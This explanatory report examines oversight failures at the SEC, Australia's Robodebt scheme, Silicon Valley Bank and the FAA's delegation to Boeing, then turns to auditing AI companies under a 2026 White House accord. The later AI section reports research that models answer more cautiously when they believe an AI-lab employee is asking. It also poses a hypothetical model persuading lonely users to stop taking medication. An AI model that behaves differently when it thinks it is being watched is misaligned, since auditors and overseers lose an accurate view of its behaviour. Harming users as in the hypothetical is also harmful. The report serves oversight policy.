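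Long acquaintance with one company can make an investigator less alert. Medtech Insight's *BFFs With FDA* describes research by management professors who found that medical device makers had a higher risk of poor quality and costly recalls when the same FDA investigators inspected them repeatedly. American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* reports a similar GAO warning about officials who oversee the same bank for years and grow close to its managers. An agency can respond by rotating its investigators among companies, which preserves their general skill. If they leave the agency altogether, the familiarity ends too, but the agency loses that skill.

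### How organizations forget

Organizational forgetting is the loss of what an organization has learned by doing its work. David and Brachet studied it in ambulance companies in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (2011). A company can lose this knowledge when experienced workers leave or when those who stay fall out of practice. David and Brachet found that both happened, and that departures had twice the effect of skill decay.

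Ambulance crews handle emergencies often and usually find out soon whether they did well. Financial investigators may see only a few serious frauds in a career and never learn about the ones they missed. The two-to-one ratio may therefore not hold for oversight bodies, but both kinds of loss surely occur there. The smaller loss, from lack of practice, matters especially when a mandate is narrowed, because staff can keep their jobs and still lose a skill. Even a long-serving investigator is out of practice if she has not read a subprime loan file in ten years.

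AI tools can have a similar effect by doing the work that people would otherwise practice on. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on experienced doctors at four Polish medical centers that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before the centers introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The patients were not randomly assigned, so something else may have contributed to the drop.

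Beginners may never acquire the skill. In an experiment that Anthropic published in January 2026, a group of mostly junior programmers learned to use an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, and those without one averaged 67%. An agency that lets AI sort its complaints may well find familiar problems faster, but it should still have some staff regularly read unsorted complaints. Otherwise it will eventually have nobody who can tell when the software is missing something.

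Several US agencies have recently lost enough staff to be compared with Little Rock. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, shrank from more than 6,300 employees at the end of 2024 to just over 5,000 a year later, according to American Banker's *FDIC staff reductions raise watchdog concerns*. The division that deals with failed banks lost 22% of its staff in 2025, and 28% of the remaining staff could retire in 2026. The FDA has generally lost investigators of drug manufacturers faster than it could replace them, and it told GAO that the resulting inexperience limited the number of inspections it could complete. Staff have also left the US government's AI testing institute.

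*Banks Start Fresh Amid Regulatory Turnover* (Alix) describes a 2026 survey in which 35% of bank leaders considered their latest examiner inexperienced compared with previous years. The figure was 42% among banks whose main regulator was the FDIC. Bankers may be quick to call an examiner inexperienced when they dislike the findings, but the higher figure at the FDIC fits its loss of staff. It is too early to know whether banks have more freedom as a result, or what they will do with it, and in the Dallas district the most expensive consequences took years to appear.

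Rehiring might not be enough to repair the damage. Wagner (2025) argues in *How Not to Design Expert Bureaucracy* that long before the 2025 cuts, political officials could control the work of US agency scientists at every stage, largely in secret. If she is right, an agency could rehire all its toxicologists and still publish only the findings its leaders liked. But staffing has to come first, because an agency without toxicologists can't produce toxicology findings at all.

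### The Office of Technology Assessment

The US Congress once had a staff to study the effects of new technologies before there were any rules to enforce. It created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, partly because legislators depended on the executive branch for technical advice. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, governed it. For a major study, the staff brought together outside experts and groups with a stake in the subject, sent drafts out for review, and gave Congress options without recommending one.

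The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) published about 750 studies. It did not take complaints or inspect companies, but it could examine a practice that no regulator had been told to watch. In 1983 it reviewed the research on lie detectors and found little support for using them to screen job applicants. Five years later Congress barred most private employers from using them this way. In 1987 OTA studied employers who used computers to count their workers' keystrokes and time their phone calls, a practice whose growth no single complaint would have revealed.

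Republicans won control of both houses of Congress in 1994 after promising to reduce spending, and closing OTA let them start the cuts with Congress's own budget. The office cost about $22 million a year and had around 200 employees. Its critics argued that GAO, the Congressional Research Service and the National Academies could do the same work. They also said its studies, which often took more than a year, came too late for the votes they were supposed to inform. Some Republicans had distrusted OTA since the 1980s, when it doubted that President Reagan's planned missile defense would work. Congress stopped funding the office, and it closed in September 1995.

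The complaint about speed was fair for a bill due for a vote the next month, but much less so for harms that build up over a decade, where a careful study can take eighteen months and still be early. The argument about duplication depended on other bodies taking over OTA's work, and for several years none did so on a comparable scale. GAO mainly audited government programs, and the Congressional Research Service mainly summarized existing knowledge. GAO tried out its first technology assessment, on the use of biometrics such as fingerprints at the border, in 2002, when OTA's staff had already been working elsewhere for seven years.

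In January 2019 GAO combined and expanded this work in a new team called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics, which grew to more than a hundred people within a few years. The team has assessed AI in medicine and the environmental and human effects of generative AI, and like OTA it sets out policy options. It improves on OTA in some ways, since it publishes two-page briefings for legislators and GAO has a legal right to see federal agencies' records.

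But the team also audits federal science programs, and it completes only a handful of full technology assessments in a typical year. OTA averaged about thirty publications a year, although many were short. GAO's team also has no bipartisan board of legislators to choose its subjects and defend it, so it is a substantial but partial replacement for OTA. Nobody can say which harms Congress noticed late because OTA was gone. The Dallas thrift district could be compared with other districts, but no similar comparison is possible for Congress.

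Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could reopen the office by funding it. House appropriators proposed $6 million to do so in 2019, but the final budget did not include the money. In 2025 they proposed cutting GAO's budget by almost half, which Congress also declined to do.

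## Why do investigators with full powers still miss what is in front of them?

An oversight body can keep its complaints, records and experienced staff and still miss a harm. The British sociologist Barry Turner studied official inquiries into accidents and argued, in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), that disasters usually have an "incubation period" of years, in which events contradict what people believe about a danger but nobody notices them or puts them together. In 1966 a heap of colliery waste slid onto a school in Aberfan, Wales, and killed 144 people. Three years earlier, local officials had written to the National Coal Board about the danger to the school. Turner observed that organizations tend to dismiss such warnings from outsiders. He also described "decoy" problems, in which people deal with a well-defined hazard and feel safe while a vaguer and worse one keeps growing.

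In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "structural secrecy" to describe how dividing an organization's work among offices and specialists can keep warnings from the people who need them, even if nobody hides anything. The night before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, engineers at the company that built its booster rockets warned that cold weather might stop the rubber seals from working. Some NASA managers heard the warning, but the officials who gave final approval for the launch did not.

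Turner and Vaughan both worked backward from disasters, so their accounts explain how a warning got lost better than they predict which warnings will get lost.

### Six complaints about Bernard Madoff

Bernard Madoff, a prominent New York stockbroker, ran a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with money from later ones. The SEC regulated his firm and could demand its records. The agency's inspector general, H. David Kotz, told the Senate that the SEC received six substantive complaints about Madoff's investment business between June 1992 and his confession in December 2008 (*Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, 2009). One arrived in three versions. In the last version, from 2005, the sender listed about thirty warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely".

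The SEC opened three examinations and two investigations, but its staff never confirmed with an independent outsider that Madoff was actually trading.

| Inquiry | What prompted it | What staff looked into | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 examination and investigation | Suspicion that an associate of Madoff's was running a Ponzi scheme | Mainly the associate | Staff got the share depository's records from Madoff himself |
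| 2004 examination, Washington | A hedge fund manager's complaint | Front-running | Staff drafted a request for trading data but never sent it |
| 2005 examination, New York | Emails that examiners found at another firm | Front-running and cherry-picking | A bank reported no recent trades in Madoff's account, and nobody followed up |
| 2006 investigation | The complaint with thirty warning signs | Mostly whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser | The brokers' self-regulatory body reported no options positions, and nobody followed up |

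Front-running means trading just before a customer's large order to profit from the price change that order will cause. Cherry-picking means assigning the winning trades to favored accounts.

The hedge fund manager's complaint questioned whether Madoff could be trading options in such volume and noted that nobody else could reproduce his returns. It did not mention front-running. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009) explains that the Washington team chose to focus on front-running because that was its area of expertise, though a separate tip had also suggested it. The examinations were a case of structural secrecy inside a single agency. The SEC's specialists in investment advisers would have known to check the returns and find out who held the customers' assets, but neither team asked for their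 help.

Front-running was also a decoy in Turner's sense. The New York examiners closed their examination when they concluded that Madoff was not front-running, even though they still could not explain his profits.

The two teams did not know about each other until May 2005, when Madoff told the New York examiners that their Washington colleagues already had the information they wanted. The Washington team had not entered its examination in the agency's tracking system. Managers moved the team to a review of mutual funds before it had finished the examination, and it never returned to Madoff.

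A simple comparison would have exposed him. The Depository Trust Company keeps records of the shares that brokerages hold. Consultants for the inspector general later obtained its figures for Madoff's holdings in fourteen large companies on January 26, 2005. They compared these with the trade confirmations he had sent to a single investment fund:

**shares claimed ÷ shares held = 35,682,300 ÷ 90,200 ≈ 396**

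Madoff should have held at least as many shares as he reported to this one fund, and he eventually told examiners that he traded for about fifteen clients.

The check would have worked only for dates when Madoff claimed to own shares. On some days he claimed to have put the fund's whole portfolio into US Treasury bills, which foreign institutions can also hold. Private investors could not see the depository's records at all, yet Kotz found that numerous private firms had looked at the same warning signs and decided against investing with him.

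The examiners had ordinary reasons for not checking. The Washington team thought reviewing the trading data would take too long. A New York supervisor told his staff not to contact the funds that invested with Madoff, apparently in part because he feared a lawsuit if they withdrew their money. The SEC's head of examinations pointed out that a small staff had to cover a large number of firms. That may justify examining few firms thoroughly, but the New York team spent several months on Madoff and had time to send the depository a request. However, its members were relatively inexperienced and did not understand how Madoff settled his trades.

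Kotz found no evidence that personal ties or pressure from senior officials had influenced the work, which counts against regulatory capture as an explanation. He also found that the examinations had themselves done harm, because Madoff cited them to reassure hesitant investors.

### How Robodebt created false debts

Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman investigates complaints about government departments. It can also open an investigation on its own initiative and require officials to hand over documents. In January 2017 it used both powers to investigate Robodebt, the automated welfare-debt scheme.

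Unemployment benefits in Australia depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered a whole year. Robodebt dealt with this by averaging:

**assumed income per fortnight = income for the year ÷ 26**

Suppose, with simplified rules, that someone without work gets $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 in that fortnight. A woman has no work for the first half of the year and correctly receives $500 in each of 13 fortnights. She then finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. The computer averages her $26,000 income over the whole year, which gives $1,000 a fortnight, even for the fortnights in which she earned nothing. With that income, she would have been entitled to only $50. The computer therefore calculates that the government overpaid her by $450 a fortnight and bills her for 13 × $450, or $5,850, although she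 owes nothing.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone whose pay never changes, but people who claim benefits for part of a year rarely have steady pay. To get the debt cancelled, the woman would have to produce payslips that might be several years old. According to Canberra Daily's *Revealed*, the scheme recovered more than $750 million from almost 400,000 people between 2016 and 2019. Many of them, though not all, owed nothing.

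### What the Ombudsman asked and what the department withheld

The Ombudsman began investigating because of the many complaints it received, so the early part of the case pipeline had worked. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman gives evidence at Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023) describes how the office asked the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, for relevant documents, including legal advice. The department withheld some, and The New Daily's *Department withheld key robodebt advice from Commonwealth Ombudsman* (2023) reports that these included key documents about the scheme's potential illegality. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law.

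This secrecy was deliberate, unlike the kind Vaughan described. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* concluded that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation. The Commission did not refer the official for prosecution, because there was too little admissible evidence.

Deception explains only part of the failure. Richard Glenn, then acting Ombudsman, had doubts about the legal advice he did receive. According to InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023), he later testified that those doubts should have led him to refer the department to a tribunal. A draft of his report raised questions about legality, but the final version did not. His office also did not seek outside legal advice.

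The final report criticized several aspects of the scheme but accepted that the debts were accurate given the information the department had. In the example above, the department did not know when the woman had earned her money. If the investigators had recalculated a few dozen debts from people's payslips, they would have seen how much difference this missing information made. Instead, the report gave the scheme a "veneer of legitimacy", according to the Royal Commission, as quoted in The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*. The SEC's examinations had given Madoff much the same appearance of legitimacy.

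### Why tribunal decisions did not add up to a warning

People who disputed a debt could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and some won. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. But the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, and they did not bind the department in other cases.

If the department had appealed, the question would have gone to a level where decisions were public. It chose not to, and kept using the same calculation on other people. Each defeat settled only one debt out of hundreds of thousands. Each tribunal member saw only a few appeals, and the department, which saw all the results, had little reason to look for a pattern that would discredit its own scheme.

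The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded in a court case that one debt calculated that way was unlawful. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. Its findings describe the scheme as "neither fair nor legal" (quoted in barnoldlaw, *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023). The commissioner was also disheartened by how little the Ombudsman, the tribunal and two other oversight bodies had done to hinder the scheme, according to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

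### Silicon Valley Bank's 31 open findings

Federal Reserve supervisors found many problems at Silicon Valley Bank before it failed on March 10, 2023. The bank served mainly technology and life-science companies. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of its new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. Most of its deposits exceeded the deposit insurance limit, so customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. They withdrew more than $40 billion on March 9, and the bank expected to lose over $100 billion more the next day.

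The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its 2023 review reports that Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings, which are formal notices telling a bank to fix something. That was about three times the number at similar banks. But supervisors did not downgrade the bank until August 2022. They also spent more than seven months preparing an enforcement agreement, and the bank failed before they delivered it. In mid-February 2023, a briefing for the Board of Governors had named the bank as an example of a large firm with "significant safety and soundness risks".

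Officials noticed many of Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses but were slow to see which ones could destroy it. Of the 31 findings in the Federal Reserve's list, about thirteen concern computer systems and data security, six concern the bank's ability to meet withdrawals, and only one, from November 2022, concerns interest rates. Supervisors had seen weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk as early as 2020, but raised them only as advice. According to Banking Exchange's *Federal Reserve should have scrutinized SVB's interest rate risk*, they did not specifically review that risk despite warnings about rising rates.

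The bank's own models were a poor guide. It had exceeded its internal limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017, and in April 2022 it responded by changing an assumption about its deposits instead of reducing the risk. Its public accounts for the end of 2022 were more informative, showing that the bonds it planned to hold to maturity had lost about $15 billion in value, nearly as much as its equity of about $16 billion.

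An earlier rating also hindered the supervisors. When the bank passed $100 billion in assets in 2021, a new team of supervisors took over and inherited a satisfactory rating. That November the team found six basic weaknesses in how the bank prepared for withdrawals. But supervisors had confirmed the rating only in July, and some staff questioned whether it was reasonable to change it so soon.

### Did a change of policy slow the supervisors?

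Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led the 2023 review, which attributed part of the delay to a change in supervisory policy under his predecessor. Staff said in interviews that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticizing one, though no formal policy required this. In 2021, staff dropped a planned enforcement agreement about the bank's computer systems because they felt policymakers would not pursue it. Scheduled hours of supervision at the bank also fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic.

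The claim about policy is hard to test because staff who failed to act have an obvious reason to blame policy, and the review concedes that policy's effect on this bank is difficult to judge. In *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, bankregblog called the review's most interesting conclusions its "most nebulous".

In testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023), a witness called the claim the wrong diagnosis and argued that supervisors focused on processes rather than material risks. The list of findings gives this some support. Supervisors had issued 54 findings since 2019, so they were evidently willing to criticize the bank, but much of their criticism concerned matters that did not cause its failure.

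The timing also raises a problem for Barr's explanation. His predecessor's term as vice chair ended in October 2021, but the long delay over the enforcement agreement came in 2022 and 2023. Staff can remain cautious after the official who encouraged caution has left, but the change of policy better explains why they dropped one agreement in 2021 than why they failed to deliver the later one in time.

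Michelle Bowman, who now holds the post, commissioned another review. In September 2026, she said its early results supported her call for new reporting practices among supervisors (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman calls for supervisory reform after preliminary SVB report*). EconoTimes' *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says* reports her view that supervisors knew of the bank's major vulnerabilities by about June 2022.

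Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure* that some observers doubted the new review would be apolitical. Barr's review is open to the same doubt, because he was judging a predecessor whose policies he wanted to change. Still, both vice chairs accept that supervisors saw serious weaknesses and did too little about them.

### What a wider mandate would have changed

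The SEC already had the powers it needed to catch Madoff, but its examiners did not check his claims with the depository, compare notes with the other office, or keep going once they had ruled out front-running. The teams had also narrowed their question to suit their expertise, much as an agency with a strong core mission does. This is easier to correct than a narrow law, because a manager can widen an examination without waiting for a legislature.

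Australia's Ombudsman could already ask whether Robodebt was lawful, and the office removed that question from a draft, so a wider mandate would not have helped. The tribunal might have benefited from one, because its members could decide only the appeals in front of them. If they had also had a duty to report repeated errors to someone outside the department, their separate decisions might have served as a warning.

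At Silicon Valley Bank, the size threshold for closer supervision did matter. In 2018, after Congress loosened the law, the Federal Reserve raised the threshold for its more demanding program from $50 billion in assets to $100 billion. This delayed the bank's entry into the program by at least three years. When the bank entered, its supervisory team grew from about eight people to twenty. Senior officials' concern that supervisors would apply the stricter standards too early had also discouraged supervisors from preparing for the change. Under the old threshold, a larger team would have started work before the bank's fastest growth. That team might have understood the danger sooner, but it would still have had to act on what it found.

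All of these officials could have learned more by using powers they already had. But a Federal Reserve examiner who wanted to look into a nonbank mortgage lender in 1999 first needed someone to make an exception to the policy in Letter CA 98-1 or change it.

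## What happens when companies inspect themselves?

The SEC's examiners looked into Madoff's firm themselves. Other regulators use delegated inspection, in which the regulated firm, or someone it pays, carries out checks on the regulator's behalf. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify the design of every airliner built in the United States, but the manufacturer's employees review most of the calculations and tests and approve them for the FAA.

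Agencies usually let companies inspect themselves because they are short of staff. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the work it delegates. Expertise is also scarce, since the people who best understand a new flight-control system are usually the ones who designed it. Delegation also saves time, because a company engineer can approve a test report the day a colleague finishes it, while an FAA engineer may have dozens of others to read first.

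### From examining airplanes to examining procedures

For decades the FAA appointed individual engineers at each manufacturer as its representatives. The manufacturer paid them, but they dealt directly with the FAA. A 2005 rule let the agency authorize a whole company instead, and Boeing received this authority in 2009. Boeing then chose the representatives, who reported to Boeing managers. During the 737 MAX years, about 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

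The office had more than thirty representatives to oversee for each of its own employees, so it could not repeat their work. It mainly checked whether Boeing had sound procedures for approving designs and followed them. This is sensible for routine items, because a federal engineer doesn't need to recalculate the strength of a seat bracket that has hardly changed in twenty years. But an engineer who spends years reading procedure manuals gets little practice working out how a control system might fail.

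In 1980 a National Research Council panel warned that the FAA's technical competence was falling behind the industry's. In 1993 GAO found that the FAA was delegating up to 95% of certification work and that its staff were not keeping up with new technology. The FAA needs this technical competence to decide what it can safely delegate.

### How MCAS grew

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 as an update of a 1960s design. Its larger engines, mounted higher and farther forward, tended to push the nose up in some maneuvers. Boeing countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically turned the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing on the tail, to bring the nose down.

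In the original design, MCAS acted only in rare high-speed maneuvers. It needed two signals, a high g-force and a steep angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and it could turn the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after flight tests revealed handling problems at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to slow flight. G-forces are normal there, so Boeing dropped that signal. The stabilizer also has to turn farther in slow air to have the same effect, and the new limit was much higher:

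**0.27 degrees per second × 9.3 seconds ≈ 2.5 degrees**

MCAS could also act again five seconds after the pilots corrected it, if the angle still seemed too steep. The stabilizer could turn just under 5 degrees in the nose-down direction, so two uncorrected activations could take it to its limit. The airplane had two sensors for measuring the angle, but MCAS used only one at a time.

On October 29, 2018, a sensor on a Lion Air jet leaving Jakarta read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots countered it more than twenty times before the airplane dived into the Java Sea. On March 10, 2019, another faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. That airplane also crashed, and 346 people died in the two accidents.

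### What the FAA did not know

The FAA first delegated about a third of the MAX's certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The New York Times reported in July 2019 that two relatively inexperienced FAA engineers had overseen the early work on MCAS, and that the agency later let Boeing approve the system. When Boeing expanded MCAS, FAA rules did not require a new formal review. According to the Seattle Times, the safety assessment that Boeing gave the FAA still listed a limit of 0.6 degrees on how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail.

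The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but that key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training said they did not. Early in 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the training officials to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and they agreed. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived these officials. A jury acquitted the one who stood trial. His lawyers had argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change either.

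The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported in October 2019 that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, through "disconnected groups", which made the system's implications hard to recognize. This is what Vaughan called structural secrecy, although here some of the groups worked for the company. The panel believed that if FAA specialists had known the details, they would probably have demanded closer scrutiny of this new use of the stabilizer.

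In a harsher report in September 2020, the Democratic staff of the House transportation committee blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and secrecy as well as "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to a false activation within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. Four of the employees who represented the FAA at Boeing knew about this, but none told the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives who responded reported perceiving potential "undue pressure".

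### The case for delegation

The FAA might not have caught the fault even if it had kept the work. Its flight-test staff knew about the larger MCAS and did not stop it. In December 2018, after the first crash, the agency's analysts estimated that the MAX might have about fifteen more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet without a fix. The FAA itself decided to let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, so delegation cannot explain that decision. In January 2020, a committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary to review certification concluded that delegation was effective and that the FAA should keep it.

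Aviation's safety record also supports delegation. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra's *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024) estimates that one passenger died for every 13.7 million boardings worldwide between 2018 and 2022, compared with one for every 350,000 between 1968 and 1977. The risk fell 39-fold, even though the later period includes both MAX crashes. Europe's regulator relies on manufacturers' engineers in a similar way.

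Better engines and training, confidential reporting by pilots and independent accident investigation all contributed to this record, so it is hard to say how much delegation helped. The record does show that an industry can be safe when its regulator delegates work to companies. But most of that work is checking familiar hazards against written standards. With MCAS, somebody had to recognize that a modest system had become dangerous, and the FAA had delegated approval of the system before it changed.

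### What Congress and the FAA changed

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 kept delegation but limited it. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can operate safety-critical functions without a pilot's command, and about later changes to those systems. The FAA must approve each new company representative, and it must review certain critical or novel features itself before delegating their certification. The law also forbids managers from interfering with the representatives' work.

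Making the representatives independent was harder. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the law reported that Boeing's new structure reduced interference, but that retaliation through salaries and furlough decisions was still possible. In September 2025, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for various violations. The agency said that in one of them, a Boeing employee had pressed a representative to approve a 737 MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule, even though the representative believed the plane did not meet the standards.

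Checking a company's procedures also had weaknesses. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a new Boeing 737 MAX in flight because workers had not put back four bolts. The FAA's head, Mike Whitaker, told the Senate that his agency had been "too hands-off, too focused on paperwork audits". FAA inspectors then spent more time in Boeing's factory.

The FAA had also stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for individual airplanes, for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In 2025 it renewed Boeing's broader authority for three years. That September it began letting Boeing issue the certificates again in alternate weeks, with FAA inspectors issuing them in the other weeks. The agency said this would give its inspectors more time to watch production, which is a good use of delegation if they do spend the time there.

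### Who picks and pays the inspector

The US government tried two ways of inspecting steamboats in the nineteenth century, when their boilers often exploded. Under an 1838 law, a federal judge appointed inspectors when a boat's owner applied for one, and the owner paid five dollars for each inspection. The law set no standard for how strong a boiler had to be. Explosions continued, and in 1852 Congress created a federal service whose salaried inspectors tested boilers under pressure, licensed pilots and engineers, and investigated accidents. The historian John Burke, in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), credits the second law with a marked fall in deaths.

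The 1852 law changed too many things at once for anyone to credit the salaries alone. It also left out freight boats, ferries and tugs, which Congress added in 1871. In 1865 a boiler explosion on the overloaded passenger steamer Sultana killed more than 1,100 people. A 2026 law review note, *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, counts the steamboat laws among regulations that failed to prevent the harms they addressed. It argues that regulating a new technology takes technical expertise, central oversight and the ability to adapt.

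An experiment in Gujarat, India, provides better evidence about who should pay auditors. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, who describe the experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), assigned auditors at random to one group of factories, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment does not separate the effect of the payments from that of the repeat measurements, but a government could adopt both. Because it concerned a known pollutant with a legal limit, the experiment is evidence about honest reporting and provides little evidence about whether auditors would notice a new danger.

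### AI companies and their auditors

The leading American AI companies are now setting up their own inspections. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company agreed to monitor its most advanced models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats. An internal team and an independent external auditor or evaluator must each check that the monitoring and other controls work, and both report to an independent committee of the company's board. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump said AI firms should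 police themselves.

On December 3 the White House announced dates for these steps. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* names the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. By December 31 each is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, minimum internal standards for those controls are due, and the companies aim to have the board committees meet. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date has been set for the auditors to finish.

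The companies will pick the auditors and presumably pay them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could agree to examine very little, or could assess controls it had helped design. The objection is sound, although Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules.

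| | 1838 steamboat law | 1852 steamboat law | Boeing 737 MAX | 2026 Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the inspector | A judge, at the owner's request | Federal officials | Boeing | The AI company |
| Who pays | The owner, for each inspection | The government | Boeing | Presumably the AI company |
| What the inspector checks | Hull and boilers | Hull, boilers and crew's qualifications | Whether designs meet FAA rules | Whether the company's controls work |
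| What the government receives | A certificate | The findings of its own inspectors | Details mainly of items the FAA kept | No audit report required |

The Accord is weaker than the FAA's arrangement in one important respect, which is that no US agency has the job of certifying AI models. The law gives the FAA that job for aircraft, so it could take work back from Boeing. Audits produce information for others to act on (Diakopoulos 2026, *Auditing AI Behavior*), and under the Accord, acting on it is up to the company's own directors. Officials may still hear about serious failures, because the administration's task force told the companies in October to report incidents (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

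The auditors also have the narrow task of assessing whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". Suppose a company monitors its model for attempts to hack other computers, and the monitor works perfectly. The auditor can give the company a good report even if the same model is persuading lonely users to stop taking their medication, because the company has no control for that.

### What auditors can see

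The Accord does not settle how much access the auditors will get. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more specific proposal that September, under which outside evaluators would work inside AI companies. At Anthropic, they would have about as much access as the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. The company could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but could not remove a finding for being unfavorable.

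Krywko asked specialists about this plan in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around thirty AI companies, argued that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need to talk to people. But he warned that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticize them. The law professor Lilian Edwards called the plan a recipe for "cultural capture". Boeing's representatives had a similar problem, and Boeing also paid their salaries.

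Testing the model directly also has problems. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, reported that models responded differently to the same task depending on who they believed was asking. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when they believed the user worked at an AI lab. An auditor whom a model takes for an employee may therefore see slightly better behavior than the public does.

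### Which tests governments should run themselves

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compare nine auditing systems in industries including aviation, nuclear power and finance, and propose dividing AI audits between public bodies and private firms according to how much access the work requires. In a "black-box" test, an evaluator sends a model questions and reads its answers. A "white-box" test gives full access to the model's internal workings, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and a "gray-box" test gives partial access. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies be directly involved in safety-critical tests, especially gray-box and white-box ones. Private firms could run black-box tests and audit a company's security and management, under public oversight.

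One argument is that an auditor's independence matters more when a mistake could harm many outsiders, when claims are hard to verify, and when the auditor has to handle secrets such as a model's weights, which a thief could use to run the model without the company's safeguards. Auditors that a company picks have a reason to be lenient, because they want to be hired again. But private firms can usually expand faster and find specialists more easily than a government can, which matters for routine tests that many companies need.

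Stein and colleagues compared who does what in each industry but did not measure whether the arrangements worked. They place aviation among the industries where public bodies are most involved, yet the FAA did not understand MCAS. Making a public body formally responsible for white-box tests would therefore not be enough if its staff saw only what the company chose to explain.

An audit can be divided into developing the methods, collecting the evidence and judging it. A government could pay private firms to collect evidence from models while its own staff decided what to test and judged the results. Officials could then add tests for a new danger without waiting for a company to create a control for it, and they would get regular practice in judging evidence.

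Finding auditors may be the hardest part. An Illinois law already requires audits of AI developers by a profession that does not yet exist, as Bramwell (2026) points out in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that public auditing in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the European Union could require hundreds of employees. Public bodies are also not automatically independent. Staff at the US AI testing institute have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

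## What has happened to the government institutes that test AI models?

Britain and the United States each announced a government body for testing AI models, called the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023, when Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety. Such institutes usually cannot block a model's release or compel its developer to hand it over. They rely on agreements with companies, and some of these agreements let institute staff try new models before the public can.

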